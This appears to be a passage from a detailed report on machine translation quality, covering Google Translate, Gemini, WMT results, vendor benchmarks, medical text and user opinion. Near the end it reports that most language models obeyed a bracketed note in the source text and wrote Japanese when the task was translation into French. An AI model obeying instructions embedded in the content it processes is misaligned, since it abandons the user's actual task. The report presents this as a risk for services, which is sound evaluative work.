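Google Translate's chrF++ scores fell for many languages in 2026, but that is not enough to show that its translations got worse. Most of the falls were small, and a new model that paraphrased more freely would lower many languages' scores at once. No one judged the old and new outputs side by side, so a real decline is also possible.

These snapshots probably don't measure Gemini. Bansal and colleagues used Google Cloud's API, whose standard model is still the neural one, whereas the Gemini upgrade went to the Translate app, its website and Search. They also tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the same sentences. It scored about the same as the API from English to Hindi (61.75 against 61.76 on chrF++), well below it from English to Nepali (49.4 against 56.2), and above it from Sorani, another Kurdish language, to English (60.7 against 57.1). But Flash-Lite is a small, cheap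 model, and Google hasn't said whether Translate uses it.

### Gemini and written text

In December 2025, Google announced that Gemini had brought "state-of-the-art text translation quality" to Search and the Translate app. It said the translations would be smarter and more natural, especially for idioms, slang and local expressions. Google gave the example of an English sentence containing "stole my thunder", which the service now translates into Spanish with a phrase about stealing the limelight instead of word for word.

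The post gives no score for Google Translate before or after the change. Its only evidence for "state-of-the-art" is a footnote citing "leading performance" on the WMT25 benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in most language pairs in that year's human evaluation, which Kocmi and colleagues organised.

That result is weak evidence of how much Google Translate improved. Google's post doesn't specify which Gemini model Translate uses, and a free service that handles a trillion words a month may well run a smaller, faster one. WMT also compared different systems in a single year. It didn't compare the old Google Translate with the new one, which wasn't public yet.

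The languages don't match up well either. Google named Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and German among those it had upgraded, for translation to and from English. WMT25 didn't test translation into English, so it provides no evidence for half of those directions. It also left out Spanish. The organisers scored translation into German and Hindi only with automatic metrics, which they found to be biased that year. Of the five languages, only Chinese and Japanese had human scores.

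Two of the organisers work at Google, but this matters less than the other gaps because their fellow organisers came from Microsoft, Cohere and many universities, and the group published all the translations and human scores.

*Beyond the Marketing*, an article in the trade magazine MultiLingual, makes a similar complaint about the whole industry. It criticises Google and OpenAI for announcing breakthroughs in nuance without publishing evaluation data that others could use to verify them. It also mentions independent reviewers who found that Gemini handles English idioms more naturally than earlier models did but still has some trouble with ambiguous ones, though it gives no figures. The article names Gemini 3 Pro as the engine of Google's translation system, which goes further than Google's own announcement.

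Google's claim about idioms would be easy to test. Judges could compare translations of a list like Isabelle and Kuhn's 24 French idioms, extended to a few more languages, without knowing which model produced each translation. This would show whether Gemini translates idioms better.

Outside testers can now compare Google's new model directly with the old one, which they could not do in 2016. Where the app offers both a Gemini mode and a classic mode, as 石井 found in Japan, they can translate the same text with both on the same day and have professionals score the results blind, without needing saved output from earlier years. This would work only while Google keeps both modes, and it would miss any changes to the classic model over time.

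### Gemini and live speech

Google has published before-and-after figures for live speech translation. Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, an audio model Google released in June 2026, translates continuously instead of waiting for a speaker to finish. Google described a trade-off between waiting for more context to improve the translation and speaking immediately to keep up with the speaker.

GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) reports the results of Google's comparison of this model with its December successor, Gemini 4 Live Translate, on 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs, including English to Hindi and German to English:

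| Measure | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Translation quality, 0 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Wait before the first translated sound | 3.20 seconds | 1.83 seconds |
| Average delay of each word | 4.00 seconds | 4.81 seconds |

The quality score comes from an automatic evaluation of translation errors, so 0.64 doesn't mean that 64% of the words are right. A rise of 0.10 in about six months is a good sign, especially since Google ran both models on the same speech. But the test is Google's own, and software rather than listeners scored the translations. Each language pair also had only about 125 segments on average, so the results for any single pair are much less certain than the overall figure.

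Part of the gain may come from waiting longer. The new model starts speaking sooner, but it delivers each word almost a second later on average, so it can use more of the sentence. This should help most when languages order their words differently, and Google reports better results for such pairs, including English and Hindi. Someone following a lecture would probably accept the delay for a better translation, but in a conversation it means a longer pause before each reply.

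The test used Google's API, and GeekRadar points out that the delays may not be the same on every phone, in every room or for every language in the app. The scores also can't be compared with scores for written text, because a speech system has to recognize the spoken words before it can translate them.

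## How do commercial services compare with other systems and with human translators?

In the mid-2010s the best public translation services were among the strongest systems that researchers could test. General-purpose language models have since overtaken them, though a service can be overtaken while still improving. In 2025 the best of these models scored at least as high as professional translators in most of the language pairs where human judges at WMT rated both.

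### The anonymous services at WMT

WMT's organisers don't reveal which companies are behind labels such as ONLINE-A, ONLINE-B and ONLINE-W. Each label appears to refer to the same service from year to year, but the competitors change, so a service's rank depends on the other entrants as well as on its own quality.

In 2014, when most systems were statistical, WMT's judges ranked ONLINE-B first from German to English and joint first, with a University of Edinburgh system, from English to German. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators rate the German output of seven machine systems from 2020, and ONLINE-B came sixth. By 2020, companies and research teams were building neural systems specially for the contest, often combining several models, which would be too expensive for a free service.

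In 2023 the organisers added OpenAI's GPT-4. Professional annotators gave its German translations the best MQM score of any machine system. ONLINE-W and ONLINE-B came next, ahead of every research team's entry. Over nine years, ONLINE-B went from joint first to sixth to third among the machines, while its translations almost certainly kept improving.

The scores behind these ranks also depend on who judges. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* had new annotators score a sample of WMT output from eight English-to-Russian systems, including ONLINE-G. On the original ESA scores, seven of the eight systems were too close to separate, and ONLINE-G averaged 85.6. The new annotators, using the same method, gave the same ONLINE-G translations an average of 68.0. The study's own method, which separated all eight systems, gave ONLINE-G 74.4.

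### The 2018 claim of human parity

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its researchers had built a system that translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Hany Hassan and colleagues presented the evidence in *Achieving Human Parity on Chinese to English News Translation*. They defined parity as having no statistically significant difference between judges' scores for a machine's translations and their scores for human translations of the same test set.

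Microsoft researchers used WMT's 2017 news test and paid professionals for a new English translation of it. Bilingual crowd workers then saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one translation and scored it from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system and the new human translation both averaged about 69, and two public services, ONLINE-A and ONLINE-B, scored lower. Microsoft's best system was a research system that combined several neural models, so the result didn't apply to the Microsoft Translator people were using.

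Two groups retested the claim within months, using Microsoft's published translations. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk suspected that judging sentences one by one had hidden some of the machine's mistakes. A sentence can look fine alone but use a different name for the same company as the sentence before it. The three asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions, showing them either single sentences or whole articles. Some judged adequacy against the Chinese source, and others judged the fluency of the English alone.

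| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Only the top row, the closest to Microsoft's own test, shows no significant preference for the human translation. The professionals preferred the human version for fluency even when judging single sentences. Microsoft hadn't asked its crowd workers to judge fluency separately.

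In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Antonio Toral, Sheila Castilho, Ke Hu and Andy Way examined the test set and found that many of its Chinese sentences had themselves been translated from English, which makes them easier to translate back. They had people rank the human translation, Microsoft's and Google Translate's. The human translation was clearly better than Microsoft's on sentences originally written in Chinese, but there was no significant difference on those originally written in English. Professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and saw a wider gap between human and machine translation.

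Microsoft's definition has another weakness, because it makes a small or careless evaluation more likely to find parity than a large and careful one.

By 2025 WMT had fixed both problems the critics identified by using only original source texts and showing judges each segment in context. Even so, human translations no longer always rank first. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) compared research systems with eight language models and four public services, and the human translation was in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs. In 2025 it was in the top group for 6 of 15 pairs.

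### Services, language models and people in 2025

The WMT25 campaign covered 60 systems. Research teams and companies entered 36, and the organisers, Kocmi and colleagues, added 20 language models, one older translation model and three public services labelled ONLINE-B, ONLINE-G and ONLINE-W. The organisers could afford to have people judge about 18 systems per language pair. They reserved eight of these places for small open models and filled the rest with the systems that scored best on automatic metrics.

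ONLINE-B got a place in six of the 16 language pairs, while ONLINE-G and ONLINE-W didn't get a place in any. The scores below are averages on the 0–100 ESA scale. Judges scored 19 translations in each pair, including the human one. A range such as 7–8 means the scores were too close to separate the systems.

| English into | ONLINE-B's place | ONLINE-B | Best machine system | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
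| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 3–4 | 90.6 | 94.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 88.7 |
| Icelandic | 7 | 51.8 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 87.5 |
| Estonian | 7–8 | 60.2 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 83.1 |
| Japanese | 8–14 | 78.0 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 89.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 12–16 | 1.7 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 78.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 14–15 | 67.2 | 94.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 92.6 |

ONLINE-B scored lower than the best language model in every language compared, by 4 points in Serbian and by more than 25 in Icelandic and Bhojpuri. But it scored higher than Claude 4 in Icelandic (51.8 against 47.8) and Estonian (60.2 against 53.0), so a specialised translation service could still beat a leading general-purpose model in some smaller languages.

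ONLINE-B's best result, in Serbian, is doubtful. The test asked for Cyrillic, and some judges marked every word of a Latin-script translation as an error, taking off 10 to 90 points. ONLINE-B avoided this penalty because it writes Serbian in Cyrillic whichever script is requested. In a separate test that asked for Latin script, 98% of its words were in Cyrillic.

A translation researcher then re-annotated nine of the Serbian translations on 40 documents. ONLINE-B had a much lower score and more errors than in the official results. It was about level with UvA-MT, a University of Amsterdam system that the official judges had placed tenth to fifteenth. This was one person's work on a small sample, but it means that a rank of 3–4 probably overstates the service's quality.

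Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues report that it also matched or beat the human translation in 10 of those 14. Their tables show no human translation for one of the ten, English to Italian, so nine is a fairer count.

Gemini's translations were probably too expensive for a free service to offer. The organisers left its "thinking" mode on, so the model reasoned at length before answering. It produced 16.4 million tokens for the main test set and cost about $251. GPT-4.1 produced 3.5 million tokens and cost $32, and DeepSeek-V3 cost under $7. DeepSeek-V3 still scored higher than the human translation from English to Russian (73.6 against 70.5) and from Czech to German (88.1 against 82.8). Kocmi and colleagues couldn't tell how much thinking mode contributed to Gemini's lead.

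### What "human" means in these rankings

The human translation ranked first alone in five language pairs in 2025: English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and Japanese into Chinese. From English to Korean, it shared first place with Gemini and Shy-hunyuan-MT. It ranked eleventh to thirteenth from English to Chinese and ninth to eleventh from English to Russian.

This spread probably reflects differences between translators as well as between languages. Different sponsors paid for different language pairs, so several translation agencies did the work. Kocmi and colleagues note that their human translations don't go through the same checks as a sworn translation or a published novel. "Better than human" is therefore best read as better than one agency's ordinary professional translation of a difficult text.

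Judges who look for errors may also miss some of what a good translator does. In the Serbian re-annotation, the researcher marked passages that moved away from the English wording but kept the full meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's, but 1% or less in most of the others, including ONLINE-B's. Gemini still had fewer errors and a higher score than the human translator. GemTrans, a research system that made many grammar mistakes, had the highest share of these passages, at 5.7%.

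*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* reaches a similar conclusion for English to Russian. The machine systems in its sample scored higher than the human reference on accuracy, previously a weakness of neural translation. The ranking depended on which quality was scored, and no system was best on every one.

### The 2026 campaign

WMT (2026) planned to collect translations from online services again, but to include fewer proprietary language models and concentrate on open ones.

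Kanojia and colleagues used scores released by the organisers to compare their own entry, a collection of translations from seven models, with the six strongest competitors on identical segments. Across about 7,450 segments in 16 language pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an average of 6.8 points higher than their entry on the 100-point scale. Three systems built for the contest, TRIVE, Wayfinder and Lumen, scored 6.6 to 6.7 points higher, UvA-MT 4.8 and GPT-5.5 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, therefore did as well as the best systems built for the contest.

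Most of the specially built systems weren't rivals to language models anyway, because they ran on them. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, describe the steps:

1. Gemini 3.5 Flash translates a document, then gets its own translation back seven times with a request to improve it. GPT-5.4 does the same. This gives eight versions from each model.
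2. Gemini 3.5 Flash compares every pair of versions from the same model and picks the better one. It sees each pair twice, in both orders, because judges of this kind tend to favour a translation for its position.
3. The version with the most wins from each model goes into a final round against the other model's versions.

This takes 16 translations and 142 comparisons per document. A year earlier, the same group had entered a fine-tuned open model with 12 billion parameters, which finished fifth to tenth at best. The new method did much better, but it scored about two points below a single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only half a point above GPT-5.5.

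Smaller models built for translation did much worse. Kanojia and colleagues' entry scored 14 to 17 points below the six leaders on segments where it used a translation from one of five open models, including Google's TranslateGemma and Tencent's HY-MT1.5. It scored within about two points of the leaders where it used GPT-5.5 or Gemini. The leaders scored almost the same on both groups of segments, so harder texts don't explain the gap.

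Only six of these 16 language pairs included human translations, some written from scratch and others made by correcting machine translations. The ones from scratch had the highest average of all 44 entries, but that average covers different segments from the machines' averages, so comparing scores on shared segments is more reliable. On the segments they shared with Kanojia and colleagues' entry, translations from scratch scored 5.7 points higher and corrected ones 5.8 points higher. The six strongest machine systems were on average 5.3 points ahead of that entry in the same six language pairs. By this measure, people and the best machines were about level, with people perhaps slightly ahead.

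Judges marked 1.22 errors per segment in the human translations done from scratch, 0.30 of them major. In the machine translations that people had corrected, they marked 0.81 errors per segment, but 0.36 were major. Correcting a machine's draft seems to remove many minor errors but leave a few serious ones. This evidence is weak, because the two kinds of translation may not have covered the same segments.

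Kim and colleagues built a language-model judge that ranked human translations made from scratch in the middle, whereas human judges ranked them at the top. Language-model judges may therefore underrate good human translations, and rankings that rely on these judges could exaggerate how far machines have overtaken people.

### What the sellers' own tests show

Most comparisons that name Google, Microsoft or DeepL come from companies that sell translation, and the company's own product nearly always comes out well. The results for its competitors can still be useful, because the company has little reason to favour one over another.

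When DeepL launched its next-generation model in July 2024, it reported that language experts in blind tests had preferred its translations 1.3 times as often as Google Translate's, 1.7 times as often as ChatGPT-4's and 2.3 times as often as Microsoft's. If there were no ties, experts chose DeepL over Google 57% of the time, a modest lead. DeepL also claimed that Google's output needed twice as many edits as its own to reach the same quality, and ChatGPT-4's three times as many. DeepL chose the texts and language pairs itself.

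DeepL also did better than Google in a 2026 test. *North Small Translate* compares Cohere's new translation model with the two services and about a dozen language models. Cohere sells translation models, and the report's lead author, Tom Kocmi, also organises WMT's general translation task, a conflict of interest that the report discloses. The table shows some of the results.

| System | WMT26 test, language-model judge | Extended WMT24 test, xCOMET | Following a glossary | Translating inside web or data code |
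|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 83.6 | 80.6 | 89.7 | 93.7 |
| DeepL (next-generation) | 81.4 | 81.8 | 47.8 | 64.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.5 | 79.2 | 92.1 | 95.1 |
| Google Translate | 68.2 | 80.8 | 38.1 | 48.8 |

Google Translate was within a point of DeepL and ahead of Cohere's model on the older test, but on the 2026 test it was 13 points behind DeepL and ranked fourteenth of the 16 systems. Harder texts probably account for part of the gap, and the instructions attached to the 2026 texts, which Google Translate doesn't normally receive, may account for more of it. Its low scores in the last two columns are consistent with this.

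DeepL ranks fifth in Cohere's table, but the table includes only models with fewer than a trillion parameters, which leaves out Gemini, GPT and Claude.

Tencent's *Hy-MT3* report covers the biggest proprietary models and Microsoft Translator. Tencent scored them with its own language-model judge, TransRubric, on WMT26 and on FLORES-200, an older set of single sentences in many languages. The FLORES scores below are for translation between English and 31 other languages, excluding Chinese.

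| System | FLORES-200 | WMT26 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, thinking mode | 95.2 | 89.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking mode | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.2 | 80.0 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 66.5 |
| Hy-MT3, smallest version | 88.2 | 70.6 |
| iFlytek | 87.1 | 60.3 |

Microsoft was 6 points behind GPT-6.1 Sol on the simple sentences and 23 points behind on WMT26. The GEMBA judge, which Tencent ran as a check, gave smaller gaps of 4 and 15 points. Users may hardly notice the difference between a conventional service and the best language model when translating short, plain sentences, but they probably would with a long informal conversation or a set of instructions.

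The smallest Hy-MT3 model, with only 1.8 billion parameters, beat Microsoft on the harder test with both judges. Tencent had an interest in that result, and it counted empty translations as zero, which would lower the score of any service that doesn't support one of the languages. Tencent also doesn't specify whether it tested Microsoft's standard neural model or one of the optional language models.

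Few companies repeat the same measurement over several years. Alconost's *Best LLM for Translation in 2026* (2026) gives monthly average quality scores for six engines from January 2024 to April 2026. Gemini rose from the mid-60s to the low 80s, while DeepL and Anthropic's models improved more slowly. Alconost is a translation agency that charges for choosing engines and correcting their output, so it benefits if customers find the choice difficult. The monthly averages can also shift when the mix of texts and languages changes.

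Intento, which sells software that sends customers' texts to whichever engine suits them, publishes a larger benchmark every year. The 2026 edition covers 229 translation products and models and 100 languages. Intento has a commercial interest in its view that no engine is best at everything, but the WMT25 results support that view, because the ranking of systems changed from language to language.

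Translated, an Italian translation company, has the longest data series based on human translators' work. It measures how many seconds per word its professional translators spend correcting machine output. In 2022 it reported that the average had fallen from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to about 2, and that translators need about 1 second per word to check a colleague's good translation. By this measure, machine translation had closed about 60% of the gap with human translation in seven years. Translated predicted that the gap could disappear within the decade.

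Editing time is a practical measure that reference translations can't distort. But the figures come from Translated's own engine, which learns from its translators' corrections, so they don't show how fast Google Translate or DeepL improved. Editors also work faster as they gain experience and their software improves. A translator who trusts the machine too much will finish quickly but leave its mistakes in the text.

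## Which languages and kinds of text lag behind?

A service's accuracy varies widely between languages and between kinds of text, which its average score doesn't show. In recent tests, services did worst on smaller languages, speech, slang, idioms and specialist terms. A service that does well on one of these can do badly on another.

### Scores by language and by kind of text

For WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues published the highest score any entry reached for each language and each kind of text. Human translations counted as entries, so the highest score didn't always come from a machine. The table shows a selection of these scores on the 0–100 ESA scale.

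| English into | Fiction | Speech | Social media | News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 98.8 | 88.3 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 94.5 |
| Japanese | 98.4 | 86.3 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 91.4 |
| Czech | 96.1 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| Icelandic | 87.4 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 87.5 |
| Estonian | 96.8 | 71.0 | 88.9 | 83.0 | 84.9 |
| Italian | 87.0 | 71.9 | 83.4 | 86.1 | 82.1 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 88.4 | 80.8 | 84.3 | 74.7 | 82.0 |
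| Maasai | 17.5 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 11.5 |

Kocmi and colleagues warn that the averages can't be used to rank the languages. Bhojpuri, for example, scores four points higher than Czech, although developers have far more Czech text to train on. The Icelandic figures appear to be for the human translation, since the best machine system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged only 77.6.

Strict judging alone can't explain the Maasai result, because the systems often wrote Swahili, which many Maasai people speak but which belongs to a different language family. Kocmi and colleagues call the machine translations largely unusable. But the judges also gave the professional human translation only 9.6 points, so either it was poor or they rejected good work. We therefore can't tell from this test how far the machines were behind a person.

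Scores for different kinds of text are safer to compare within a language, because the same judges scored them all. Excluding Maasai, the best scores for translation from English averaged 94.5 for fiction, 89.0 for social media, 87.5 for news and 82.8 for speech. Speech had the lowest score in nine of the twelve languages. Most systems worked from automatic transcripts, so speech recognition errors were already in the text before translation began. The high scores for fiction are less convincing, because the organisers didn't pick the stories for difficulty.

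### Google Translate in 107 languages

People judged only 16 language pairs at WMT25, while Google Translate covers almost 250 languages. The widest human evaluation of the service is Benjamin's *Empirical Evaluation of Google Translate across 107 Languages*, a chapter of his web-book *Teach You Backwards*, with results last updated in March 2020. Benjamin tested translation from English into all 107 other languages that Google offered at the time, following his earlier results for 50 languages, which Aiken used in his 2019 article.

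Benjamin used Google Translate to translate 20 short English expressions containing "out", such as "out of focus" and "out of wedlock". Native speakers, including a nurse, a diplomat and a high-school student, compared each translation with an English paraphrase and marked it as good, understandable or wrong. A translation of "out of steam", for example, had to convey exhaustion, not the absence of steam.

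| Share of phrases that were at least understandable | Number of languages |
|---|---|
| 75% or more | 4 |
| 50% to 72.5% | 39 |
| 25% to 47.5% | 48 |
| Below 25% | 16 |

Afrikaans scored highest, at 87.5%, followed by German, Portuguese and Spanish. Bengali, one of the world's most widely spoken languages, scored zero, as did Haitian Creole and Tajik. On a stricter score that gave full credit for good translations and half credit for understandable ones, only 12 languages reached 50%.

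The percentages depend heavily on which phrases were tested. "Out of the office" was understandable in 84% of the translations and "out cold" in 10%. Most languages had a single judge, and Benjamin advises readers to allow a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Judges with excellent English also tended to be more generous. For Indonesian, a speaker who worked at a European Google office gave a score 10 points higher than one who had always lived in Indonesia.

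Short phrases are also a hard test because full sentences give the system more context. Haitian Creole scored zero, yet Benjamin estimated that a Haitian news article translated into French would be more than half understandable. The study is therefore better evidence of which languages lagged than of how often ordinary translations failed. It also predates Google's use of large language models.

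Translations between two languages other than English were probably worse than those to or from English. According to *Teach You Backwards*, Google nearly always translated first into English and then into the target language, so errors could build up. Benjamin estimated the result by multiplying the two languages' scores. For example, Serbian scored 55% and Russian 50%, so Serbian to Russian would score 27.5%. By this method, only about 1% of 5,151 such pairs would be understandable more than half the time.

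These language pairs were not tested, and the method used to predict their scores assumes that a language scores the same in both directions. The prediction was too low for at least one text, a German Wikipedia passage whose French translation was much more readable than the predicted 49.5%.

### Hard examples in 109 languages

No one seems to have repeated Benjamin's study since Google expanded its list of languages. The nearest recent counterpart is *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,456 difficult examples in 109 languages from 307 contributors.

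A contributor writes a source text, a correct translation and one or more rules that describe a specific mistake. Up to ten systems, including Google Translate, then translate the text, and a language model checks each translation against the rules. An example enters the collection only if all but two of the systems fail and the contributor's translation passes. A second contributor who knows the languages reviews the example.

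One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The nurses are men, so the rule for Czech forbids *sestra*, a word for a female nurse. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it.

The table shows results for 911 of the harder text-only examples. The middle column is the share of translations that passed every rule, as checked by the open model Gemma 4. The other two columns are average scores out of 100 from 22 bilingual annotators, who rated a smaller sample first without seeing the rules and then after seeing them.

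| Translation | Passed all rules | Human score, rules hidden | Human score, rules shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.1% | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.3% | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 39.4 | 27.7 |

Google Translate's 2.9% is not its pass rate on ordinary sentences, because the contributors kept examples that the systems on their screens got wrong, and Google Translate was one of those systems. Selection alone doesn't explain the low score, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also on their screens and did far better, while Lara, a translation service the contributors did not see, passed only 2.3%.

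Some of Google's mistakes were in languages with little training data. In Hausa, *marka-marka* describes torrential rain, but Google wrote "This monsoon is marked." It turned a Yoruba statement about people who sang earlier into the question "Did some people sing before you?" In Greek, it partly copied an idiom for a disaster as "Claf' the Charalambe". Benjamin found similar failures, in which the service translated the words of an idiom but not its meaning.

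Accuracy depends on the subject of the text as well as the language. Outside researchers added special test sets to WMT25, where the public service ONLINE-G had very uneven results from English to Icelandic. It ranked first on legal terms from the European Economic Area agreement, ninth on sports and 31st on informal Reddit posts. Official Icelandic translations of European law probably gave it good training data. ONLINE-B was steadier, ranking fifth, sixth and fifth in the same three categories.

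### Medical text

Researchers have tested Google Translate on medical text since at least 2014, when Sumant Patil and Patrick Davies published a study in the BMJ. They used it to translate ten phrases that doctors say to patients and relatives into 26 languages, and native speakers translated the results back into English. In Swahili, "Your child is fitting" (having a seizure) became "Your child is dead".

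In 2019 Elaine Khoong and colleagues tested machine translation on real discharge instructions written by emergency doctors. Taira and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, used 20 typical phrases from such instructions and asked native speakers whether the translations kept the meaning. One Armenian translation told patients to take an "anti-tank missile" for pain instead of ibuprofen.

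| Study | Text | Accurate or meaning kept | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and Davies, 2014 | 10 phrases, 26 languages | 57.7% overall; 74% for Western European languages, 45% for African ones | Share not measured |
| Khoong and colleagues, 2019 | 647 sentences, 2 languages | Spanish 92%, Chinese 81% | Spanish 2%, Chinese 8% |
| Taira and colleagues, 2021 | 20 phrases, several languages | 82.5% overall; Spanish 94%, Armenian 55% | Share not measured |

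The rise from 57.7% to 82.5% does not measure progress, because Patil and Davies included many more small languages and each study had its own texts, judges and definition of a correct translation. Figures for a single language are also hard to compare. Spanish scored 92% in 2019 and 94% in 2021, but the first figure comes from doctors' own notes and the second from stock phrases.

Percentages per sentence can also understate the risk to a patient. The 100 sets of instructions in the 2019 study averaged between six and seven sentences each. If the dangerous sentences were spread at random, about four in ten Chinese sets and one in eight Spanish sets would contain at least one. The real shares are probably lower, because mistakes tend to cluster in difficult texts.

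In a 2016 pilot study, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material*, Google Translate made more mistakes as the English required a higher reading level, especially in Chinese. Its translations of "Stop smoking" got full marks in both Spanish and Chinese. A professional translator did much better than Google in Chinese but not significantly better in Spanish, and one of the translator's Spanish sentences could have harmed a patient.

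The 2026 study *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* compared Google Translate with ChatGPT-4 in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. A hospital's medical translators judged the results. The two tools had similar overall scores, but ChatGPT-4 did better in Albanian and made no harmful errors. The study still recommends human oversight. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't cover the strongest language models of 2026.

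Bansal and colleagues used the same medical sentences in 2023, 2025 and 2026, but scored the translations with software. No one appears to have repeated a medical test with the same text and human judges, so there is no reliable figure for how much safer medical translations have become.

### Specialist terms and long documents

A translation can be correct and still use the wrong term for a particular company or profession. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of whether systems follow a glossary. The first test used single sentences from software documentation by the German company SAP, translated from English into German, Russian and Spanish. Each sentence came with a glossary, usually of one or two terms, and strong systems used the required term more than 97% of the time.

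The glossary made a large difference. When the researchers replaced it with other words from the reference translation, a leading system built on OpenAI's o3 used SAP's term only 49% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem for ordinary text, because the researchers chose sentences in which human editors had corrected a term.

The second test used annual reports from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, with extracts of up to 2,000 English words and glossaries of up to 1,000 entries. The four competing systems averaged between 73% and 84%. One system, MeGuMa, scored 97% from English to Chinese but 62% from Chinese to English. The scoring program accepts only the exact terms, so it counts acceptable synonyms as mistakes.

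Google Translate and DeepL did not take part, so these results don't show how well either service follows a glossary.

Human editing still considerably improves machine translations of specialised text. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared DeepL, Systran and eTranslation (the European Commission's service) on such text. Human judges and automatic metrics both ranked DeepL's unedited translations first, but the judges gave Systran's the highest score after editing. Editing raised the judges' scores by an average of 26 points when language-technology experts made the corrections and 16 points when translators did.

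### Informal text and gender

Informal writing is hard to translate for different reasons, such as misspellings, missing vowels and stretched words like "mooooorreeee". One of the extra test sets at WMT25 used Reddit posts with these features. ONLINE-B ranked 29th from English to Russian and 26th from English to Serbian, but fifth for Icelandic. ONLINE-G ranked between 31st and 33rd in all three languages.

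These rankings are uncertain because they come from CometKiwi, the metric that performed poorly elsewhere at WMT25. It sometimes gave higher scores to systems that copied a stretched word instead of translating it. Still, Bawden and Sagot, who designed the test, found that systems varied widely in how they handled such text, although some larger models did better.

Grammatical gender is another source of error. Russian and Serbian past-tense verbs show whether the writer is a man or a woman, but the English "I bought" doesn't. Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski tested this with 1,000 Amazon product reviews. Kocmi and colleagues report that most systems used masculine forms more often than feminine ones, and none used feminine forms more often overall. Seven systems in each language were roughly balanced, but even these favoured different genders for different kinds of product. ONLINE-B ranked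 third for Serbian and 28th for Russian.

The nurse sentence shows a different mistake, because its context does reveal the gender. Language models often miss such clues, even though they can produce the right words. In a separate experiment, Zouhar and colleagues gave several models the rules for each example before they translated it, and the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. When the models had to write their own rules first, it reached only 13.0%. Some of the gain is unsurprising, because many of the human-written rules nearly give away the answer, for instance by explaining that "babka" means a pastry.

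Language models also make mistakes that older services avoid. In one example, an English sentence came after a note in brackets saying that the target language should be Japanese, although the task was to translate everything into French. Most of the language models followed the note and wrote Japanese, while Google Translate correctly translated both the note and the sentence into French. This could become a problem for services that switch to language models, since the texts people translate sometimes contain instructions.

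### What users report

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Wang, Reiter and colleagues analysed 79,286 posts and comments about machine translation, written between 2019 and 2025 on Reddit, Facebook, Bluesky and Mastodon. They used a language model to sort the writers into four groups and another program to label each post as positive, neutral or negative. The table shows the percentage of positive posts minus the percentage of negative ones. "Conventional services" are Google Translate, DeepL and two smaller tools.

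| Group | Conventional services | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | +21.1 | +7.8 |
| Language learners | +3.9 | +29.7 |
| Translation companies | +15.8 | +14.1 |
| Professional translators | −20.8 | −25.6 |

Only the language learners clearly preferred language models, which have scored higher than conventional services in recent tests. Learners may prefer them because they can ask a chatbot questions about a translation. Translators were the most negative about both kinds of system. Wang and colleagues suggest that translators see language models as a greater threat to their jobs, so a post can be negative even if its writer thinks the translations are good. Some translators did praise the tools for helping them work faster.

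Complaints about particular kinds of text match the tests better. Users criticised Google Translate for grammar and capitalisation errors from German to English. They also described poor results with casual and creative writing, which fits the test results for slang and idioms. Translators complained that DeepL fails on complex literary Japanese, although fiction had the highest scores at WMT25. The translators may be the better guide here, because judges who mark errors can overlook a flat style.

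Posts about translation between Arabic and English were generally positive, but ONLINE-B scored only 1.7 for Egyptian Arabic at WMT25. Both results may be right, because many systems in that test wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language that many users want.

The posts are a rough guide to users' opinions. Most were in English, and the analysis of professional translators included only 414 posts about conventional services and 211 about language models. Most posts came from Facebook, where the program correctly classified only 73% of the posts that people checked. The sample also leaves out private groups and professional forums, where translators may discuss the tools in more detail. Speakers of smaller languages are underrepresented, so the posts contain little about the languages in which the services have the most trouble.
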